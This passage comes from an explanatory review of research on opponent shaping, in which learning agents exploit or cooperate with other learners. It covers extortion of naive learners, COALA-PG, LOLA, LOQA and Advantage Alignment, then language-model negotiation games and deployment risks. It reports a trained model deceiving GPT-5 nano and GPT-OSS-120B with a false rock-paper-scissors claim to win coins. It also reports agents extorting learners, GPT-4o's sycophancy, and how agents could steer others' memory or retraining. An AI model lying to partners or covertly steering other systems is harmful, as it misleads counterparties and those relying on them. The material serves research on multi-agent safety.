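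In a further control, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. That learner did no better than before in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken it won most of the runs, but it lost all of them when the researchers changed the opponent's letters, which also changed the opponent's initial behaviour. Extra information about the current episode was therefore not enough. The control learner lacked both the shaper's record of earlier episodes and its slower updates, so this comparison can't show how much each one matters. According to online notes on the published version of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, shaping also failed when the researchers removed only the record of earlier episodes, which would make that record essential.

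The evidence therefore shows that the shaper taught the victim to cooperate, but not that it kept steering the victim afterwards. The shaper may have kept its high score only because the victim had stopped exploring. A direct test would let the trained victim continue learning with a permanent entropy bonus. If the shaper's score stayed near 4, it would have to be steering the victim continuously, whereas a fall towards 1 would mean that the victim had merely stopped exploring. Either way, a real system that learns from its encounters could suffer the same loss if its training lets exploration stop.

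Matching pennies raises the same doubt, since the victim could have cut its average loss from 0.99 to zero by choosing at random. Chicken and the stag hunt don't raise it, because swerving is the best reply to a player that drives straight, and hunting stag is the best reply to a player that hunts stag. A victim that explored would have no reason to change. In those two games, the shaper chose which of several stable outcomes the pair would reach, so they demonstrate shaping more clearly, although the victim's losses are smaller.

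The final scores also come from pairs that had trained together. M-FOS and Shaper face a new opponent in every trial, and the Shaper experiments tested the finished agent on learners it had never encountered. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* does not describe resetting the victim between trials or testing a trained shaper on a new victim. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's learning settings for different games and opponents. Their results show that a shaper can learn to exploit a particular learner over a long period of training together, which is a weaker ability than exploiting learners it has never encountered.

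The researchers note that they used a single small model, games with only two moves, and players that could not talk. Larger models might be better at shaping others or harder to shape. Conversation could help a shaper build trust, but it would also give the victim more ways to discover what the shaper is doing.

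## Why two agents that try to extort each other end up cooperating

M-FOS learned to exploit naive learners, yet two M-FOS agents cooperated after their training gradually switched from naive learners to self-play. Two studies by Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team explain how learning to exploit others could lead to cooperation. In 2024, Meulemans and colleagues argued that when two extortioners meet, each gains by giving in to the other. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues reported that the same process can occur among agents that weren't designed to shape their opponents, if they train against varied enough strategies.

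### Why an extortioner gives in

Both studies use payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. As before, each cooperative move lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Meulemans and colleagues first trained learning-aware agents against naive learners, using memory-one policies and exact gradients. As in ShapeLLM, naive learners updated after every episode and learning-aware agents only after a whole trial. The learning-aware agents learned to extort, even if they started out always defecting. Their learned policies closely fit Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random policies did not.

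The three-to-one extortion strategy described earlier shows why a learner gives in to extortion. The extortioner cooperates with probability 0.5 if its opponent cooperated in the last round, plus 0.3 if it cooperated itself. One cooperative move by the opponent therefore adds 0.5 expected cooperative moves by the extortioner in the next round, 0.15 in the round after that, and about 0.71 in total. The opponent gives up 1 to cooperate and gets back 1.43, a gain of 0.43. The extortioner gains 1.29, three times as much, but a naive learner's gradient depends only on its own gain, so it still points towards cooperation.

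The researchers then paired two agents that had learned to extort. If both used the strategy above, each would return only 71% of the cooperation it received, so cooperation would die out and both would earn 0. But each would still gain 0.43 from every extra cooperative move.

Neither agent changes its policy during a trial, so each learns from the ordinary naive gradient and responds to the other's extortion as a naive learner would. In the experiment, both agents' extortion policies gradually turned into cooperative ones. This would explain why M-FOS agents benefited from meeting naive learners before they met each other.

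### Why the naive learners have to stay

Agents that trained against both naive learners and each other from the start also learned to cooperate, but agents that trained only against each other defected. In a purely learning-aware group, no agent's policy changes during a trial, so an agent never observes that rewarding cooperation makes an opponent cooperate more. It gets only the naive gradient, which usually leads to defection.

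Naive learners supply the missing incentive to cooperate, because an agent that always defects can earn more from them by sometimes cooperating after they have cooperated. At that point, the gradient would change only this response, leaving the other three responses and the opening move as they are. Meulemans and colleagues tested this with agents that began with about a 1% chance of cooperating in any situation. The agents soon learned to reward cooperation. They took longer to start cooperating in the opening round, but once they did, they quickly reached full cooperation with each other.

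Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium in the mixed population. Mutual tit-for-tat is not one either, because a slightly different policy shapes naive learners faster. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with each other.

### Credit when the opponent learns from a batch

With neural networks, agents have to estimate these gradients from play. This is difficult because a reinforcement learner normally averages over a batch of episodes for each update. Suppose a naive learner plays 16 games in parallel before each update. An action in one game has only about a sixteenth of the influence on the update that it would have if that were the only game, but the updated policy then plays in all 16 games.

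Meulemans and colleagues derived a rule that accounts for both effects, called co-agent learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG). For a batch of B games, the gradient is

E[Σ ∇ log π(a | h) · (R_now / B + R_later)]

The sum runs over every action a in every game, and h is the history of that game, including earlier episodes. R_now is the agent's return from the rest of the current episode in the game where it took the action. R_later is its return from all later episodes, averaged over the B games. The rule needs no second derivatives and no access to the opponent's policy or learning rule.

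M-FOS's policy-gradient update, which the researchers reconstructed from its public code, lacks the division by B. It therefore gives the current episode B times too much weight. Suppose that B is 16, and that defecting now earns 1 extra point in the current episode but makes the opponent less cooperative, which costs 0.1 points per game later:

| Rule | Current episode | Later episodes | Total |
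|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | +0.06 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| M-FOS | +1.00 | −0.10 | +0.90 |

The M-FOS update favours defecting, even though defecting lowers the average return per game by 0.04. The part of the update that rewards shaping shrinks as the batch grows. This bias affects the version of M-FOS that Lu and colleagues used in the Coin Game, but not the prisoner's dilemma results described earlier, because those experiments used exact returns.

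### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on trials of 20 episodes of 10 rounds each. When their only opponents were naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than M-FOS agents. They kept the learner's defection rate low early in the trial and exploited the learner towards the end, whereas M-FOS agents defected from the beginning.

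The researchers then trained groups of four learning-aware agents, which met naive learners in 75% of trials and each other in the rest. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, although they had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced. Groups trained with the M-FOS rule defected, and COALA-PG agents also defected when the researchers removed the naive learners.

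In another test, COALA-PG and M-FOS agents trained against each other and naive learners. COALA-PG agents averaged 0.850 per round and M-FOS agents 0.853, close to the 1 that full cooperation earns. So it was enough for one kind of agent to have the correct gradient for the other to learn to cooperate too. All the M-FOS agents in these comparisons used the same single-network design as COALA-PG instead of M-FOS's original two networks, to isolate the effect of the learning rule.

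### Results in CleanUp-lite

CleanUp-lite is a two-player version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for removing dirt from the river. Apples stop growing when there are three or more patches of dirt, and each game starts with three, so one of the agents has to clean before either can pick apples. An agent can also "zap" the other agent from up to two squares away, which usually freezes the target for five steps.

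Agents trained with COALA-PG against naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive learners also earned more than they did with agents trained by other rules, because the river was cleaner and more apples grew. COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed population earned more with each other than M-FOS agents did, and they shared the cleaning more evenly.

Two things weaken this evidence. The naive learners in the mixed population began each trial as copies of the learning-aware agents, because learning the game from scratch would have taken them too many episodes. The game may also not require learning awareness. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* that two standard algorithms earned about as much in total as a method trained on the players' combined reward. They did not test COALA-PG,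 so it could still do better than all three.

### Why looking further ahead can hurt LOLA

The same two incentives explain LOLA's results. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner, which gives it a reason to reward cooperation. But the simulated learner starts from the real opponent's current policy, so after one or two simulated updates it still plays much as the opponent does. If the opponent is an extortioner, the LOLA agent also has a reason to give in.

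After 20 simulated updates, the simulated opponent may no longer resemble the real one. The LOLA agent then prepares for an opponent that has already given in, while the real opponent does the same. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead.

The agents earned low rewards together because each returned less cooperation than it received. To check whether they had instead learned always to defect, the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. Rather than always defecting, the policy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation.

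Looking more steps ahead, on its own, made two LOLA agents worse off, although it had seemed a natural remedy for LOLA's limitations. Mixing the ordinary gradient into the LOLA update improved the results, because it restored the incentive to respond to the opponent as it is now. With 20 look-ahead steps, the researchers gave the ordinary gradient 60% of the weight.

### Agents that adapt within an episode

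COALA-PG requires a designer to divide the population into naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update slowly. Weis and colleagues removed this division. Their agents played half their games against each other and half against fixed memory-one strategies with randomly drawn probabilities. The agents had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced.

To do well against random strategies, an agent must work out what its opponent is doing and switch to the best reply before the game ends. This is in-context learning: the agent adapts its behaviour to the history of the game while its network's parameters stay the same. It also makes the agent vulnerable to shaping, because an opponent that rewards cooperation will lead it to cooperate more, much as a naive learner does over many episodes. Each agent is thus a naive learner within a game, while its parameter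 updates between games can teach it to shape others.

The researchers tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other was their own, called predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds and estimate the return Q from each action. It then adjusts the network's predicted probability p of taking that action:

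π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(0.01 · Q)

If cooperating is worth 10 points more than defecting over those rounds, the odds of cooperating rise by about 10%. The agent then plays many games with the adjusted policy, and the network learns to predict those games too. Over 30 cycles, these small adjustments can add up to a large change in behaviour.

In the mixed population, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other. Early in training, they tried to extort each other at the start of a game and became more cooperative as the game went on. They mostly defected once they identified an opponent that did not reward cooperation.

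### The three-step test

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation one link at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify an unfamiliar strategy and find the best reply within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C.
3. They paired two agents that had learned to extort in the second step. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and further training strengthened the change.

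The third step was less reliable with A2C. Those agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. The sequence shows that extortion can turn into cooperation in this setting. But the agents were trained separately for each step, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that learn all these skills at once.

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers made either of two changes to the mixed population. In one, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents had little reason to learn to adapt within a game. In the other, they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent what it was facing, by giving it either the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. The agents then defected against each other.

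The second result is surprising because better information about an opponent might seem to make cooperation easier. A likely reason is that an agent can use a separate policy when it knows it is facing another learner. It no longer needs to test how the opponent responds, so the opponent has nothing to shape. The two agents are then in much the same position as ordinary naive learners.

Self-prediction was neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation here, although it could also have led PPI agents to cooperate. PPI builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a mathematical framework in which agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Such agents can reason about others that run similar algorithms, which allows forms of cooperation that agents without self-prediction cannot achieve. But A2C agents, which don't predict themselves, also cooperated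 in the mixed population, and PPI agents defected when they trained without fixed strategies.

### Small networks and a chosen population

Weis and colleagues suggest that their results offer a scalable path to cooperation, because large language models already adapt in context and learn from varied data. Their agents used a recurrent network with 128 hidden units and played only the prisoner's dilemma. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extends the first step, in which shapers exploit naive learners, to language models, but that step also has the worst outcome for the other player. Neither study tested games with more than two players.

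In both studies, the designer also chose the agents' opponents. Naive learners made up 75% of the opponents in the COALA-PG experiments. The other agents extort these learners, so a company would have little reason to keep entering them in a real market. Opponents with random fixed strategies avoid that problem, but real opponents are unlikely to be spread evenly over all possible strategies. If most of them never reward cooperation, an agent has less reason to find out whether a new opponent does.

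### Partial replications and a simpler route

Lee and colleagues independently reproduced part of the pattern. M-FOS agents trained on Lu and colleagues' gradual schedule came close to mutual cooperation from their first match. A reconstruction of COALA-PG that trained only to shape opponents came last of nine in the prisoner's dilemma tournament and earned little against copies of itself. This result fits the theory's prediction that agents will not learn to cooperate with each other if they train only against naive learners, but it does not test COALA-PG in a mixed population.

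Lee and colleagues did train their own method, DUOS, against a mixture of 40% copies of itself, 40% naive learners and 20% opponents that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. By the end of 50 matches against DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds. But when DUOS trained against copies of itself, each agent received the average of the two agents' rewards. That gave DUOS a direct incentive to cooperate with its copies, so their cooperation does not show that selfish extortion would have led to the same result.

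Morri and colleagues found a way to induce cooperation without modelling how an opponent learns. Their agent predicts how the opponent will respond to each action and estimates the value of the outcome from the opponent's position. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this value to its own and a hostile policy by subtracting it. The agent cooperates until the opponent's moves have reduced its reward by more than a set amount, then switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.

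In a prisoner's dilemma with a maximum combined reward of 6 per round, this agent and an ordinary learner reached 5.99, while two ordinary learners reached only 2. When the agent could not switch to the hostile policy, the learner exploited it and earned 3.7 to the agent's 0.7. An ordinary learner will therefore cooperate with a partner that reliably rewards and punishes it, whether or not that partner was trained to shape learning. Morri and colleagues built concern for the opponent and a rule for punishment into their agent, whereas the COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate from their own rewards.

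Wolfe and Plotkin simulated selfish learners that, when their learning rates varied, cooperated and could restore cooperation after a disturbance. Restoring it is provably impossible when all the learning rates are the same. Large groups therefore do not necessarily need learning-aware agents to cooperate.

### More than two players

An agent benefits from giving in to an extortioner because the extortioner returns some of the cooperation it receives. In a larger group, a cooperative move benefits several players at once, and some may return nothing. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested Shaper in four games with three to five players. A single shaper generally raised the group's total reward compared with a group of only naive learners, but its advantage shrank as the number of players grew.

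The effect of adding shapers on total reward depended on the game. In a game where one player had to clear a snowdrift for everyone, more shapers increased the total reward because they coordinated on which naive learner would do the work. In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when shapers were the majority because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In two games that required most players to cooperate, adding shapers generally did not help.

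These results are a reason for caution in applying the two-player explanation to groups, but they do not refute it. Souly and colleagues trained each group of shapers together by evolutionary search, selecting the groups that did best. So the shapers never went through the process that Meulemans and colleagues describe, in which each agent follows its own gradient and gives in to the others.

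## Advantage Alignment and language models that negotiate

A LOLA agent differentiates through its opponent's next update, while M-FOS and COALA-PG agents train against opponents that update many times. Both approaches need a lot of compute when the policies are language models with billions of parameters. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, developed a method that needs less. Their agents change how much the opponent stands to gain from each action, on the assumption that it will favour the actions that gain it more.

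### From the opponent's update to its action values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that the opponent chooses action b in state s with probability

π₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

where Q₂ is the opponent's Q-value, or expected return, and the sum runs over all the actions b′ it could take. Under this rule, known as a softmax, the opponent favours better actions without always choosing the best one. It chooses equally between two actions of the same value, but if one is worth 1 point more, it takes that one 73% of the time.

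The opponent's Q-values depend on what the agent does next, so the agent can change them. With the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, an opponent facing random play gains 1 by defecting, so under the softmax it cooperates 27% of the time. Against tit-for-tat at γ = 0.96, it gains 0.92 by cooperating and does so 72% of the time. A LOQA agent can therefore predict how changing its policy will affect the opponent without simulating a learning step.

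Its gradient is

E[Σ A₁(t) · (∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ))]

A₁(t) is the agent's advantage at step t, which measures how much better the moves at that step are for the agent than it would ordinarily expect from that state. The first half of the formula is the ordinary policy gradient. The second half would normally be zero, because the opponent's policy doesn't contain the agent's parameters. But the softmax assumption makes the opponent's policy depend on the opponent's Q-values, which in turn depend on the agent's policy. The agent can estimate this half from the opponent's rewards in sampled games, without second derivatives.

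In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, LOQA agents averaged 0.30 with each other, close to the 0.35 that unconditional cooperators earn, and −0.05 against an opponent that always defects. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA. On larger grids, an agent needs several moves to retaliate for a stolen coin. Every LOQA run met the strictest of three standards on grids up to 6 × 6, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it beyond 3 × 3. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, because Aghajohari and colleagues set the strictest standard with LOQA's high scores in mind and enlarged only LOQA's batches for the bigger grids, keeping the published settings for the other two methods.

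In the prisoner's dilemma, once two LOQA agents always cooperate, they get no practice at retaliating, and with further training they become less likely to punish a defection.

### The first-order update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce LOQA to a change in a single number. When the opponent has just done something that helped the agent, the agent benefits if the opponent comes to value that action more highly. The action's value to the opponent depends partly on what the agent does afterwards, so the agent should become more likely to take later actions that benefit the opponent.

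The derivation follows the same reasoning. If the opponent's policy is a softmax of βQ₂, where β sets how strongly it responds to differences in value, then log π₂ is βQ₂ minus a normalising term. Duque and colleagues ignore that term, so the second half of LOQA's gradient becomes β · A₁(t) · ∇₁Q₂(sₜ, bₜ). The agent's policy affects Q₂ through its later moves:

∇₁Q₂(sₜ, bₜ) = E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ A₂(k) ∇₁ log π₁(aₖ | sₖ)], summed over later steps k

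Each pair of steps now contributes the agent's advantage at the earlier step times the opponent's advantage at the later one. Collecting the terms that belong to the same action gives an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t), summed over earlier steps k

The added term is the agent's recent advantages multiplied by the opponent's present advantage. In practice, β is a setting that the designer chooses.

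The signs of the two factors determine whether the term rewards or punishes. Take two agents that each cooperate at random half the time, again with the payoffs from the LOLA experiments, so that each averages −1.5 a round. Mutual cooperation pays −1, an advantage of +0.5, and cooperating with a defector pays −3, an advantage of −1.5. Cooperating now has an average advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for the opponent, and defecting has the opposite effects. If only the last round counts and the product has a weight of 2, the modified advantages are:

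| Last round | Agent's past advantage | Move now | Agent's present advantage | Opponent's present advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.5 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Both cooperated | +0.5 | Defect | +0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1.5 | Cooperate | −0.5 | +1 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −1.5 | Defect | +0.5 | −1 | +3 | +3.5 |

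The term favours helping the opponent and discourages harming it after a good round, and does the reverse after a bad one. The same calculation gives cooperation a total of +2.5 if only the opponent cooperated in the last round and −1.5 if neither did, so training pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat. If the weight were below 1, however, the agent would learn to defect even after mutual cooperation.

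Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term is also a product of the two agents' advantages, provided the opponent's policy is parameterized in a particular way. They also prove that their update leaves a Nash equilibrium unchanged, because every action a player uses there has an advantage of zero and the added term disappears. They present this as a strength, but it applies to bad equilibria too. Two agents that always defect get no push towards cooperation, so the method has to steer them away before they settle there.

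### Results with small networks

In the prisoner's dilemma, recurrent networks trained with Advantage Alignment learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they did about as well as LOQA agents.

Duque and colleagues also simplified the item-splitting game of Cao and colleagues. In their version, the agents could see each other's values and made their proposals simultaneously. Agents trained with PPO asked for as much of everything as possible. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but they kept cooperating when a selfish agent took advantage of them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted an opponent that always demanded the maximum. Training was unstable, and the researchers tested the best version from each run instead of the last.

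Their hardest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The researchers grouped five copies of each trained agent with two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0, the best of ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63, and the next-best method scored 0.94.

The winning policy's agents guarded their own bushes, zapped anyone who came near and picked with moderate restraint. When β was halved, most runs produced agents that ate everything as fast as they could. When β was doubled, most runs produced agents that moved around fixed paths and spared some apples on every bush. These apple-sparing agents earned the most for the group as a whole, but greedy agents exploited them.

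### Three games for language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied Advantage Alignment to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first had to find out whether the models needed it because, unlike small networks, which start with random behaviour, language models have learned from human text and often cooperate from the start.

Their first game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt did not name the game and called the moves A and B. Labels strongly affect how models play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost every time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs changed, but played inconsistently when the same moves were called "Circle" and "Square".

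In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item they want. If they ask for more than ten of an item in total, they split the ten in proportion to their requests.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, hides the values, so the players have to talk. In each round:

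1. Each player privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. The ten coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other.
2. Each player sends one message. They take turns going first from round to round.
3. Both ask for a number of coins at the same time, and the sharing rule from Split No-Comm applies.
4. Both see the hands and the requests before the next round.

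The best plan for the pair is to be honest about their hands and give every coin to the winner. A greedy player asks for all ten coins every time. The rules imply these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy player facing a cooperator | Cooperator facing a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
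| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

Players in Trust-and-Split have little to gain by defecting. A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by demanding every coin, which makes the other player lose 50. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, a selfish learner has a reason to cooperate if its partner is just 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. For the payoffs in the LOLA experiments, the difference must be 50 percentage points.

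### The drift to greedy play

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Each model played against itself, with one set of parameters for both players.

All four models ended up at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they began above that level and drifted down. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before they collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. The models' initial cooperative habits therefore at most delayed the outcome. The result is more striking because even the weak temptation in Trust-and-Split was enough to produce it.

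### Beating GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B

The researchers next trained Qwen2.5-7B in Trust-and-Split against a partner that could not learn, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model. Qwen did badly at first, but after about 150 training steps it began to earn more than its partner, and the gap kept growing.

The agent sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beats rock and asked for the larger share on that basis. GPT-5 nano went along with it. An agent trained in the same way used the same lie to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. In the example Piche and colleagues give, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner might be deceiving it.

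Both OpenAI models date from August 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort. With more reasoning, they might well have detected a false claim about rock-paper-scissors. The GPT-5 nano result also comes from a single training run. The experiments show that an agent can discover a partner's weakness through ordinary training, without being told about it, but they are weak evidence about how easily such a lie would deceive today's best models.

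### Estimating advantages and keeping old opponents

Advantage Alignment needs estimates of both players' advantages. GRPO, a common method for training language models, estimates advantages by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each score with the average. In a game of many rounds, it would have to replay every position several times, and the number of games would grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

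Piche and colleagues instead play groups of complete games with a shared random seed, so that every game in a group has the same hands and item values. They then compare a player's return from a given round onwards with the average from the same round in the other games. If a player scores 400, 300, 260 and 220 points from round three onwards in four games, the first game gets an estimated advantage of 400 − 260 = 140. This removes the effect of chance differences in hands and item values but not the effect of what the players did earlier, so a later round in a friendly game may be compared with the same round in a hostile one.

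The agents also need varied opponents, because two copies that have both learned to defect have little to learn from each other. In half the games, the agent plays an earlier version of itself from a stored collection. These versions take little storage because training changes only some added parameters, about 0.1% of the model. Agents that used the collection without the added term still failed to learn cooperative strategies.

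If β, the weight on the added term, is too small, the agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, they can increase the term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative factors is positive. The researchers chose the smallest value that worked reliably in each game, from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

Training took about 6 hours for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 for Trust-and-Split on one graphics processor, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. LOLA would be impractical at this scale because, according to Piche and colleagues, its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters.

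### Payoffs and the attempt to exploit the trained agent

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned tit-for-tat. They earned close to 3 points per round with each other and with agents that always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, they lost only the opening round. Under the game's payoffs, tit-for-tat would average 0.9 points per round over ten rounds against that opponent, compared with 1 for defecting throughout.

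In Split No-Comm, the agents achieved about 86% of the full cooperative payoff, while two greedy agents would get 65%. The first version of the paper describes their strategy as close to "grim trigger", which never forgives a defection. The revised version includes a game in which the agent retaliated for two rounds and then resumed cooperating.

For Trust-and-Split, the researchers compared three kinds of agent:

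| Training | With its own kind | With a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | Greedy play, worth 27.5 each | Greedy play, worth 27.5 each |
| Sum of both rewards | Full cooperation, worth 50 each | Keeps cooperating and gets exploited |
| Advantage Alignment | Mostly cooperates | Almost always retaliates |

The summed-reward agents are easy to exploit, but they lose little by it. Under the game's rules, a steady cooperator facing a greedy player gets 25 points, compared with 27.5 if it were greedy too. The more serious problem is that the greedy partner gets 52.5 points, so it has no reason to change.

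Piche and colleagues tested whether an agent trained with Advantage Alignment could be exploited. They froze the agent and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent against it. The new agent learned to cooperate. It gains 5 points by making a greedy demand with the losing hand, but loses an average of 25 points if its partner retaliates in the next round. An agent trained the same way against GPT-5 nano had learned to cheat it, so this is good evidence that the Advantage Alignment agent is more robust than a model without that training.

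However, the test used a frozen agent, so an opponent could not steer its learning. An Advantage Alignment agent that kept updating might be vulnerable to a shaper like the one in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, which led a learning partner to cooperate while the shaper defected.

Training also fails fairly often. In both splitting games, two of the eight runs ended at the payoff for constant greed, and one run of the prisoner's dilemma was unstable. In the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to write its answers gradually stopped matching those used in training. The updates got worse, and the model's language drifted until it often broke the required answer format. An average such as 86% can therefore combine runs that cooperate with runs that don't.

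### Whether the messages stay truthful

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split told each other the truth about their hands, and then both demanded every coin. Training probably left the model's initial honesty in place because lying earns nothing when a partner asks for all ten coins whatever it hears. Qwen learned to lie only when its partner acted on what Qwen said.

Lying can also hurt a cooperative partner much more than greed does. A cooperator that believes every false claim of a winning hand asks for no coins in any round and earns nothing, compared with 25 points when its partner is merely greedy. The liar averages 55 points, only 2.5 more than a greedy player.

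In six of the eight runs, Advantage Alignment agents learned to ask for nearly all the coins when they had the winning hand and almost none when they had the losing one. A player holding rock knows only that its partner has paper or scissors, so the agents must have exchanged accurate information and acted on it. The agents also coped when the researchers described hands in different ways.

This honesty depends on the game revealing both hands after every round, so a player that lies can expect retaliation in the next. In the theory of cheap talk, messages can be credible when players meet repeatedly and can check them. In an ordinary negotiation, the other side may never reveal what it wanted, and an agent trained on Trust-and-Split would have no practice at detecting lies that are never exposed.

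### The other player's rewards

The added term contains the opponent's advantage, so training requires the opponent's rewards. These are available in self-play, but with an outside partner the agent would have to estimate them, and an error could reverse the sign of the term and make it reward the wrong behaviour. Duque and colleagues made the values public in their negotiation game partly for this reason, because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO. After training, the agent no longer needs the opponent's rewards and responds only to what it sees in the game.

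The language-model experiments also involved only two players. Duque and colleagues give a formula for larger groups, which they used in Commons Harvest. It multiplies the agent's recent advantages by the sum of everyone else's present advantages. If one of the agent's six co-players cheats, the formula favours actions that hurt the six as a whole, and it doesn't distinguish the cheat from the other five.

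## Risks when deployed systems learn from the agents they meet

When Piche and colleagues trained an exploiter against their Advantage Alignment agent, the agent was frozen. A company's agent may keep changing after release, because it takes notes on its dealings or because the company retrains it on them. Another agent can steer those changes if four conditions hold:

1. The target adapts to what it experiences.
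2. The shaper meets the target again after it has adapted, several times over.
3. The shaper can see how the target's behaviour has changed.
4. The shaper chooses its actions for their effect over the whole series of meetings.

The experiments in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* met all four by design. The victim in them also learned only from its games with the shaper, whereas few deployed systems learn from a single partner.

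### How deployed agents adapt

Language-model agents can adapt in three ways:

| Way of adapting | What changes | Influence of one partner |
|---|---|---|
| In context | The text the model reads during a session | Large, but it ends with the session |
| Persistent memory | Notes the agent reads in later sessions | Large, if the notes concern that partner |
| Retraining on logs | The parameters behind every copy of the model | Small, unless the partner supplies much of the data |

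Persistent memory fits the four conditions best. For *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had to build a simple memory in which their agents wrote plans and insights for their next turn. In the paper's 2026 version, they call such a module a standard component of language-model agents. A supplier's agent that negotiates with the same buyer's agent every week could influence that agent's notes, see the effect in the next week's offers and adjust. However, the ShapeLLM victim learned through parameter updates, so we can't infer from its losses how easily a shaper could exploit an agent that learns only through notes.

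Companies already retrain models on data from their users. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the software company Cursor described training a model that suggests code edits, using whether programmers accepted its suggestions as the training signal. Releasing a new version and collecting data on it took about two hours. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal for its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later named the ratings as one likely cause, and if so, users had collectively changed the model's behaviour without planning to.

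A single partner would find this much harder. Its share of a log of a million conversations is tiny, and it can't easily tell its own effect from everyone else's. But if copies of one popular shopping assistant conducted a third of a seller's negotiations, they would supply a third of the seller's training data without needing to coordinate.

The fourth condition is the least likely to arise by accident, because researchers produced the known shapers by training them over many of their opponents' updates. But a person could plan the steering and use an ordinary agent to carry it out. So far, the evidence of one agent deliberately steering another's learning comes from games. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) describe the threats they study as "not yet widely observed in practice".

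### A prisoner's dilemma between sellers

Automated pricing has a longer record. Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high, and the customers who pay those prices aren't players in the game.

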